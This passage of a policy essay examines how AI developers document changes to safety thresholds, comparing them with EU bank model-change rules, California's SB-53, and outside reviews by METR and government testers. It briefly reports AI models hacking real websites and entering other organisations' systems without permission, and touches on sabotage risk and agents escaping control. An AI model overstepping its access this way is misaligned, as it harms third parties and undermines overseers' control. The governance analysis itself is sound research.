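Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model with the unfinished filter, narrows its threshold instead of delaying the launch. A full entry might look like this:

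| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Old wording | "Meaningful help to novices" in making biological weapons |
| New wording | "Help that lets novices complete every step without an expert" |
| Direction | Loosening |
| Reason | The old wording could cover models that only save novices some time |
| First evidence | 2 March: Heron answers 74 of 100 questions correctly, above the warning score of 70 |
| Proposed | 19 March, by the head of policy, two days after the trial with biology graduates ended |
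| Adopted | 9 April, by the chief executive |
| Planned release | 14 April |
| Safeguards on 2 March | Filter unfinished, expected on 26 May |
| Finding for Heron | Old wording: reached. New wording: not reached |
| Finding for earlier models | Not reached under either wording |
| Changes to tests | None |
| Objections | Two of eight reviewers objected. One wrote that the trial had shown exactly the kind of help that the old wording was meant to catch |
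| Reply | Even with Heron's help, no graduate planned the last step correctly |
| Effect | Heron launches on 14 April instead of 26 May |

This entry would worry most readers, because the company proposed the change just after a bad result and the change saved six weeks. The reason might still be good, since the graduates did fail at the last step, but a reader could ask why the company did not judge Heron by the old wording and apply the new wording only to later models.

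Now suppose the head of policy had proposed the same change the previous November, after outside biologists tried to apply the old wording to hypothetical models and could not agree on the answers. Suppose also that the filter had been ready since February. The company would have gained almost nothing from the change, and few readers would object. A changelog that only described the revision as "clarifying the biological threshold" would fit both cases.

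### How European banks report a change

When a bank in the European Union changes a model it uses to estimate credit risk, it has to assess the change's importance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2014) sorts changes into three groups, partly by how much they reduce the bank's risk-weighted assets.

| Effect on risk-weighted assets | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| A fall of at least 1.5% in the bank's total for credit risk, or at least 15% in the part the model covers | Get the supervisor's permission first |
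| A smaller fall, but at least 5% in the part the model covers | Notify the supervisor two months in advance |
| Anything else | Notify the supervisor afterwards, at least once a year |

Only reductions count towards these limits, because a bank can't lower its capital requirement by adopting a model with a higher risk estimate. The regulation also lists kinds of change that need permission or advance notice regardless of size.

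The bank must calculate the effect on the same loans at the same date, so that changes in its lending don't affect the result. In the earlier example of a bank with 100 million of loans, a lower average risk weight cut risk-weighted assets from 80 million to 60 million. If the bank had made this 25% cut by changing its model, it would have needed permission.

A bank might try to avoid the limits by making several small changes. Four successive cuts of 4% add up to about 15%, and if the model covers only a small part of the bank's lending, the bank would only have to report each cut afterwards. The regulation therefore forbids banks from splitting a material change into smaller ones and requires them to choose the stricter category when in doubt. A similar rule would be useful for safety frameworks. Anthropic changed its automated-research threshold in February, April and July 2026, so a reader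 would want to compare the July wording with January's as well as April's.

A bank applying for permission to make a change submits its reasons, the technical documents, the independent validators' reports, the date of internal approval and the calculated effect of the change. If the change requires only notice, the bank can leave out the technical documents and the validators' reports.

The comparison takes longer for trading risk because a bank's positions change every day. Under the European Commission's 2015 amendment to the regulation, the bank calculates the risk of the same positions with both its old and new models each day for up to 15 consecutive working days, then classifies the change by the largest difference. In reply to a question from the European Central Bank, the European Banking Authority (EBA) confirmed that banks must be able to do this whenever a change requires it.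 The European Central Bank had pointed out that without the comparison, a bank might misclassify a change, so that a serious one was not properly scrutinized or a minor one waited needlessly for approval.

A newer rule for trading models, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1311* (2025), treats reductions in measured risk more strictly than increases. A bank needs permission for a change that lowers its total measured risk by at least 10%, but the threshold for an increase is 15%. The comparison must use 15 days that represent normal trading and fall within the nine months before the bank contacts its supervisor, so the bank can't choose an unusually favourable period.

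AI developers could make such a comparison faster than banks in one respect, because they already have the test results they need. But a bank's two models each produce a number, whereas a developer has to judge whether the results fit a description. Two careful assessors could disagree about whether Heron's help was "meaningful".

Banks' experience also shows that requiring permission for changes can delay improvements. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on amending Delegated Regulation (EU) No 529/2014* (2026) would reduce the number of changes to credit models that need permission. According to the EBA, applications had taken up so much of supervisors' time that banks were slow to introduce improvements. The EBA also took into account the new floors on banks' risk estimates, which have no equivalent in AI. As of June, the EBA listed the draft as not yet applicable.

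Two details of the draft would suit safety frameworks well. Banks would have to state whether a change fixes a fault in the model and, if so, whether the bank's risk controllers, its validators or the supervisor found it. They would also have to give advance notice before making their validation tests more lenient, such as by dropping a test or lowering the score needed to pass, but could report stricter tests afterwards. If AI developers followed the same rule, Heron's developer would have to give notice before raising its warning score from 70 to 80.

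### What the law requires of AI developers

The main legal duty to explain a revision comes from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). A developer must publish a safety framework if it has used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

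Within the thirty days, a developer could loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later. It must publish a summary of its risk assessment by the time it releases a new model, but the law does not require it to apply the old wording as well as the new. The law also does not define a "material" change or specify what a justification must contain, so a single sentence might be enough.

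California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. This could deter a company from inventing a reason for a revision. However, the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would rarely apply to managers who had convinced themselves of a plausible reason.

It is also unclear which document the duty applies to. GovAI notes that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations, and OpenAI has a similar Frontier Governance Framework. The law defines a framework broadly enough that it might also cover the companies' better-known policies. If it doesn't, a company could change a threshold in its main policy without having to justify the change, as long as it didn't change the compliance document.

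Regulators may learn more than the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public records requests. Developers can also redact the documents they publish, for example to protect trade secrets or security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could check the redactions later.

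The European Union and New York have similar rules. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with its AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories include a changelog with every update to their framework, explaining how and why it changed. They give the full framework to the European AI Office but can publish just a summary. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027.

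In its June proposals for legislation, Anthropic (2026) recommended that developers publish a risk report at least every six months and certify each year that they have followed their frameworks. It also proposed a useful test for redactions, which is whether the public version would lead readers to a similar conclusion about the risk as the full version. Anthropic asked for less than California does on revisions. Frameworks would have to describe the developer's process for changing them, but the proposals do not mention a published reason for each change.

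### What companies disclose voluntarily

Anthropic promises in its policy to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, which is sooner than California requires. It also keeps every past version online and provides marked-up copies of several revisions, including those that narrowed the security standard in May 2025 and introduced a new weapons threshold in May 2026. However, its archive listed no marked-up copy for the October 2024, March 2025 or February 2026 versions. In these revisions, the company stopped treating autonomous replication as a trigger, withdrew its promise to define ASL-4 tests in advance and dropped its commitment to pause.

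A marked-up copy of the February version would have been hard to read because Anthropic had rewritten nearly everything. For a rewrite, a table showing whether the company had kept, changed or dropped each old commitment would be more useful.

Anthropic's changelog usually gives a reason for each change and the date it took effect, but not when someone first proposed it or which models the company was testing at the time. It also doesn't systematically compare findings under the old and new wording. The closest example is the Opus 4.8 system card, which partially compares the old and new weapons thresholds.

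In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction in the public version of its risk reports and aims to give a brief reason for each, although it warns that many of these reasons will be very general. It had already done this in its previous report. Anthropic previously promised to show the completely unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance, but now promises it to at least 200 employees. The rest receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic reasonably wanted to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew, but it also relies on employees to object if the public version is misleading, and fewer of them can now compare that version with the full one.

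Under the July policy, a report describes the situation on its "coverage date", which can be up to 30 days before publication. Suppose a report covers events up to 15 July and comes out on 14 August, and the next one comes out six months later. If Anthropic discovered on 16 July that a safeguard was behind schedule, readers might not learn of it for seven months. Anthropic can include more recent information but does not promise that this information will be complete. For some new models, it must publish a separate analysis sooner. To judge a revision, a reader would still need to know the state of the safeguards on the day it was made, which may be long before or after the coverage date.

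About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside organisation to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could check whether the company published a changelog on time, but the review doesn't cover whether its decisions were good. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

Anthropic keeps some records of disagreement. It collects internal feedback on each risk report and passes it to the executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It published some of the disagreement over its August report, but its policy does not require it to publish objections to a report or to a change in the policy.

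OpenAI promises to give reasons only for changes to its compliance document. Google DeepMind has introduced new versions of its framework with blog posts summarizing the main changes. Such summaries are easy to read but can omit a lot, as Zhu's comparison of frameworks showed.

### Was the Mythos risk discussion late?

An undisclosed date can make it hard to tell whether a developer met its own deadlines, as a dispute about Claude Mythos Preview shows. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and published its analysis of the misalignment risk the same day. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online forum post, argued that the company had probably missed one deadline in its policy and might have missed another.

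The first deadline applied when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest risk report. It then had to publish a discussion of how the new model affected the report's analysis. On 7 April Anthropic said it had given more than 40 organisations access to the model, in addition to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. In the system card, it cited the rule about newly released models to explain why it was publishing an analysis. But many of the launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The post's author saw no principled definition of public deployment that would cover the 40 organisations but exclude the launch partners.

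One commenter replied that "public deployment" most naturally means that ordinary people can use the model, and they still could not after 7 April. On that reading, Anthropic had no public deadline to meet, and the passage in the system card might have been left over from an earlier draft. Others answered that the company should be held to its own description of the release. The author's argument seems stronger to the extent that Anthropic itself treated the April release as a public deployment, but the policy did not define the term.

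The second deadline was 30 days after Anthropic determined that a model in internal use could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, 42 days before the analysis came out. If Anthropic had made that determination on the first day, the analysis would have been 12 days late. But the policy did not specify when the company had to decide, so Anthropic could have delayed the deadline by delaying the decision. Readers could also disagree about whether the model met the condition, because Anthropic rated its misalignment risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may not be a "significant" increase. The author thought this alleged breach was much less clear than the first.

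Anthropic changed the wording of the second rule on 2 April, five days before the announcement. The rule had compared a new internal model's risks with those of the company's public models, and the new wording compared them with those of models in an earlier risk report. The changelog for that version listed three other changes and some "minor edits for style or clarity" but not this one, though it was visible in the marked-up copy. If the company had made its determination on the first day, the deadline would already have passed by 2 April, so the edit could not have prevented that breach.

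The author did not think the delay itself greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe, and was more worried that a company unable to follow a simple checklist would also get harder decisions wrong. Anthropic could answer most of the second question by publishing the date of its determination, if it made one. The July version of the policy still counts the 30 days from that determination and still does not define public deployment.

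### What disclosure would cost

Some of these facts could help attackers. A developer can fairly safely disclose that a filter for an unreleased model needs six more weeks of work, because the public cannot use the model yet. Disclosing a gap in its defences against theft is more dangerous, because the weights already exist and someone could steal them before the developer closes the gap. The developer could publish the expected date of the fix straight away and describe the weakness only after fixing it.

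Trade secrets are a harder problem for the automated-research threshold, because a developer can hardly justify its finding without revealing how much AI speeds up its research. The public version of Anthropic's August report was accurate on this point but did not show how close the company was to the threshold. METR could work that out from the full version. A developer could publish a narrow range for the speedup, or at least disclose whether a small error would change the finding.

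Publishing objections might also make employees less willing to write them down, especially if they thought a lawyer might read them out in court. The company could publish a summary of an objection without naming the employee who made it, and let that employee check the summary for accuracy. In a small team, though, colleagues would probably still guess who it was.

Karnofsky worried that companies would stop correcting bad rules if every loosening damaged their reputation. The delays at European banks give some support to a related concern, that too much procedure can hold up improvements. It would therefore make sense to require the full entry only for loosenings and for changes whose direction is unclear. A tightening or a spelling correction could go into the changelog with a one-line explanation. Because developers would classify their own changes, they would also need the banks' rule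 that doubtful cases go into the stricter category.

A company could still manipulate the record by keeping a stock of draft proposals for loosening its commitments, so that whenever a threshold became inconvenient, it could produce a proposal older than the test results. To make this harder, the developer could record each proposal at the time it was made and later publish how many it had rejected or left unused. If a company had twenty old proposals on file and adopted the one that helped its next release, that count would give readers a reason for suspicion that the dates alone would not.

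Voluntary disclosure also puts the more open companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic's critics could find its revised footnote on insiders because the company had published the old text, the new text and a reason. A competitor that replaced one document with another would leave its critics much less evidence. If the law required the same entry from every large developer, companies would no longer attract more criticism just for keeping better records.

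## What could outsiders compare the assessments with?

Even a full changelog entry would be the developer's own account. It would show when Heron's developer saw the worrying test result and how it judged the model under the old and new wording, but not whether a competent outsider would have agreed. To check the developer's judgment, outsiders can review its argument, test the model themselves, compare the model with similar ones from other developers, or see how accurate earlier assessments turned out to be.

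### Reviewing the argument

In May 2026, METR published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that rated the risk from automated research "very low". Anthropic's tests gave this rating little support. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.613 on one set of research problems, just above the 0.6 threshold where the test could no longer rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. Much of the argument for the rating therefore depended on the survey of 16 employees.

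Anthropic asked survey respondents whether, with better tools, Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. None of them thought so. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this.

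The question was coarse, since an employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 1% would both have answered no. Anthropic would have reported the same unanimous result if all 16 had put the chance at 40%. The sample was also too small to show that hardly anyone disagreed. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, a unanimous result would not have been surprising with up to about 17% of its technical staff holding the opposite view.

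METR also found that Anthropic's summary had counted one person's blank answer as a no. If that was the answer to the main question, 15 people said no instead of 16, and the 17% becomes 18%. The error barely changed the statistics, but readers of the public report could hardly have found it.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had considered only the full automation of research, although AI could speed research up a lot before fully automating it. In the same survey, employees estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Even if this did not double the pace of progress, it is hard to see why Anthropic's argument left out partial automation.

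METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because it had other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. There had also been no public reports of the model automating research in any important field since its release.

So the rating was probably right, but Anthropic had not justified it well enough. This matters because Anthropic could use the same method again. If a later model had a 40% chance of replacing a junior researcher, the survey could produce another unanimous no, and the company could honestly report that nothing had changed. Weak evidence also makes it easier for a company to believe what it wants to. METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

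METR had been more positive about Anthropic's sabotage report on the same model. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly. For both reports, METR published one review of the original text and another that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, so readers can see what changed after METR's review.

Outside reviewers rely mostly on evidence that the developer supplies. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts but still had to take many of Anthropic's statements on trust. It acknowledged that its methods would not be reliable against a developer trying to game the review.

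### Testing the same model

An outsider with access to a model can produce new evidence instead of relying on the developer's. In August 2025, OpenAI found that GPT-5 had not reached the company's High threshold for AI research. A model at that threshold would help each OpenAI researcher roughly as much as a good mid-career research engineer would. METR tested GPT-5 on software tasks of different lengths and estimated that it would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert about two and a quarter hours. METR judged that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. This result supports OpenAI's finding, although METR did not apply OpenAI's threshold.

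In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Anthropic had just withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities, so this result supports the company's judgment too. But nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test could not show how the model would do against a well-protected company.

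Outside testers sometimes find problems the developer missed. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over the computer systems it was using. OpenAI, which had already released the product, said the attack worked about half the time and that it had fixed the flaws within one business day. A flaw like this matters for the risk rating rather than the capability finding.

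When a developer and an outside tester get different scores on the same tasks, the higher score usually deserves more attention. If Heron's developer scores the model at 62, below the warning score of 70, and an outside tester gets 74, the developer probably failed to draw out everything the model could do. If the scores were reversed, the tester's 62 would not show that the model was safe, because the tester may have had only a few days with it.

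Outside testers also run out of hard tasks, as METR did with Claude Mythos 5. If the developer's tests and the outside tests are both too easy, agreement between them is weak evidence that the developer's assessment is right.

### Similar models, different decisions

Later in April, the UK institute repeated its simulated attack with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten attempts. The difference from Mythos Preview's result could easily be chance, so the models were about equally capable on this test. But OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and released it to the public with safeguards, while Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

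This does not show that OpenAI was careless or Anthropic was overcautious. The simulation covers one kind of attack, and Mythos Preview may have been better at others, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software. The companies also had different rules. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards at High but does not rule out a public release. Anthropic's policy no longer had a threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic made no capability finding to compare with OpenAI's.

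Plosser and Santos compared banks that happened to share borrowers, but bank supervisors can give every bank the same portfolio to rate. At least once a year, banks in the European Union that use their own models must estimate the risk of portfolios chosen by supervisors, including some the banks don't own. The European Banking Authority compares the results, and national supervisors investigate banks whose estimates differ a lot from those of their peers. If a bank's method clearly underestimates risk, the supervisor must make the bank fix it.

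In 2013, the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks rated the same governments, banks and companies. It calculated how each bank's capital ratio would change if the bank replaced its own estimates with the median. A ratio of 10% could have risen or fallen by as much as two percentage points, though most banks' ratios would have moved by less than one.

Such comparisons may encourage banks to copy one another. EU law therefore requires supervisors not to push banks towards a preferred method or cause herd behaviour when correcting outliers.

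AI developers could take a common test designed along the same lines:

| What would be the same for every developer | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Secret tasks, replaced regularly | Developers could otherwise train their models on them |
| Tools, number of attempts, computing budget and days of expert work | A developer that tries less hard gets a lower score |
| Models trained to refuse as little as possible | A refusal can look like a lack of ability |
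| Graders who don't know which model they are grading | They might favour one company |
| One common threshold, in addition to each developer's own | Different findings may only reflect different definitions |

Some material for comparison already exists. Anthropic makes a version of each production model that refuses less often and uses it to test for dangerous abilities. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape the companies' control. It was a pilot that covered one kind of danger rather than all the thresholds in the companies' frameworks.

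The common threshold is needed because developers can disagree about similar models and all be right under their own definitions. If AI tripled the pace of a company's progress, that would be more than the doubling in Anthropic's automated-research threshold but less than the fivefold increase in OpenAI's Critical level. Companies could keep their own thresholds alongside a common one, which would let outsiders tell whether two findings differed because of the companies' definitions or because of how they judged the evidence.

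Developers still have to judge whether a test score means that a model has reached a threshold, and they have the most freedom in making that judgment. The closest equivalent to a shared loan portfolio would therefore be a shared set of evidence. An organiser could write 12 dossiers, each describing the test results and expert trials for an unnamed model, and ask four developers which models had reached the common threshold.

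Suppose Heron's developer puts seven of the 12 models over the threshold, and the three other developers put six, seven and eight over it. Its standards are then about average. But suppose the other three all find from the dossier on Heron that the model has reached the threshold, while Heron's own developer had found that it had not. The company then seems to be judging its own model more leniently than it judges others. Economists found something similar at German banks, whose estimates were lower where they affected capital requirements.

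The other developers would also benefit if Heron were delayed, so the organiser should include assessors who don't work for a competitor. Heron's developer would probably recognise its own evidence. One disagreement would not prove much, since banks often disagree about a single borrower for reasons unrelated to capital. We could be confident of a bias only if a developer were repeatedly lenient about its own models.

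### Checking old assessments

Each risk rating depends on smaller claims, and outsiders can check some of these within months. Catastrophes are too rare for outsiders to check the rating itself against them, and a high rating may lead a company to add safeguards that prevent a catastrophe.

Anthropic made such comparisons easier in February by listing the assumptions behind its argument that its models were unlikely to sabotage its work, along with what would cast doubt on each one. One assumption was that people still took part in all critical safety and security research. It would fail if a model did nearly all the important work in one of these areas and no expert routinely reviewed that work closely. Another assumption, that capabilities would rise gradually, would fail if a new model's initial training brought gains equivalent to a fivefold increase in computing power. Outsiders could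 check these assumptions after every release, but Anthropic would have to provide some of the facts because it treats many details of its training as confidential.

Events have already tested Anthropic's monitoring, which the company's August report partly relied on to catch a model that was behaving badly. Mowshowitz responded that Anthropic had failed to notice 141,006 cases in which a model under test had unintended access to the internet, including three in which it hacked real websites. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, by late September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission. These incidents are strong evidence that Anthropic's monitoring was worse than the company thought, though they don't show how likely a catastrophe is.

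Developers could make their assessments easier to check by attaching probabilities and dates to more of these claims. Suppose a company lists 20 unrelated problems, such as a filter failing or a model passing a certain test, and gives each a 10% chance of happening within six months. If those estimates are right, we would expect two of the problems to happen, and the chance of six or more is about 1%. If six or more did happen, the company either was very unlucky or underestimated the risks. A developer that consistently underestimates ordinary problems may also underestimate catastrophic ones, but this is a guess, because the causes may be different.

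Later readers also need the original wording of earlier assessments, because later accounts can differ from it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the automated-research rating as staying at "low", although Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in February.

Anthropic's policy requires it to review some of its own past decisions. If it began using an important new model internally between two risk reports, the next report must discuss whether that decision still looks reasonable given what the company has learned since. This is useful, but Anthropic is again assessing itself.

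### Who chooses the reviewer

A reviewer who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

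Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, but it must consult its board and get the Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval. Under its July 2026 policy, a reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in the company. The people who do the work and their superiors may not have one either, or be relatives or partners of anyone at Anthropic. Reviewers should also have reasons to be candid. Anthropic's example of an unsuitable reviewer is a team whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies, so a firm that gets most of its income from AI developers might still qualify.

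METR avoids part of this problem by not accepting payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. It still needs their cooperation to see anything that isn't public.

Anthropic promises its reviewers a report with almost no redactions and asks them whether the redactions in the public version were justified. Reviewers may publish their criticisms, including of how Anthropic handled the review, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. METR had less freedom when it published its evaluation of GPT-5, because OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In METR's later study of four companies, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

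Many reviews come too late to affect a release. Anthropic sends its risk report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. It hopes reviewers will finish before the board and trust consider the report, but does not require this yet. Most of the models in a risk report are already in use. METR's review of the argument about Opus 4.6 came out a month after Anthropic gave selected customers the much more capable Mythos Preview.

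Outsiders can also test a model before it is deployed. METR (2026) lists its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, President Trump signed an order on government review of new models. Fortune (2026) described the arrangement as voluntary, and PPC Land reported that the signed order allowed 30 days for the review, down from 90 in a draft.

Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of the August report, and said it should at least request one for the next report. That report is due by mid-February 2027, and Anthropic's policy may require an outside review of it anyway, because the company disclosed in November that it had met its automated-research threshold.

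A government tester does not depend on developers for income, but it may face political pressure. The US testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has become less useful to outsiders. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House had also asked the center's officials to report to it informally. Critics feared that findings might be altered or suppressed to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

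The White House has also asked companies to hire their own auditors. In an accord signed on 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed that an independent auditor or evaluator should check whether their safety controls work. Mascellino points out that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. In early December the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

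The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for these controls, so some auditors may start before there is a standard to check against. The auditors' task is also narrower than METR's was. They could confirm that a company's monitoring works as intended without asking whether the company was right to change a threshold or to conclude that a model was below it.
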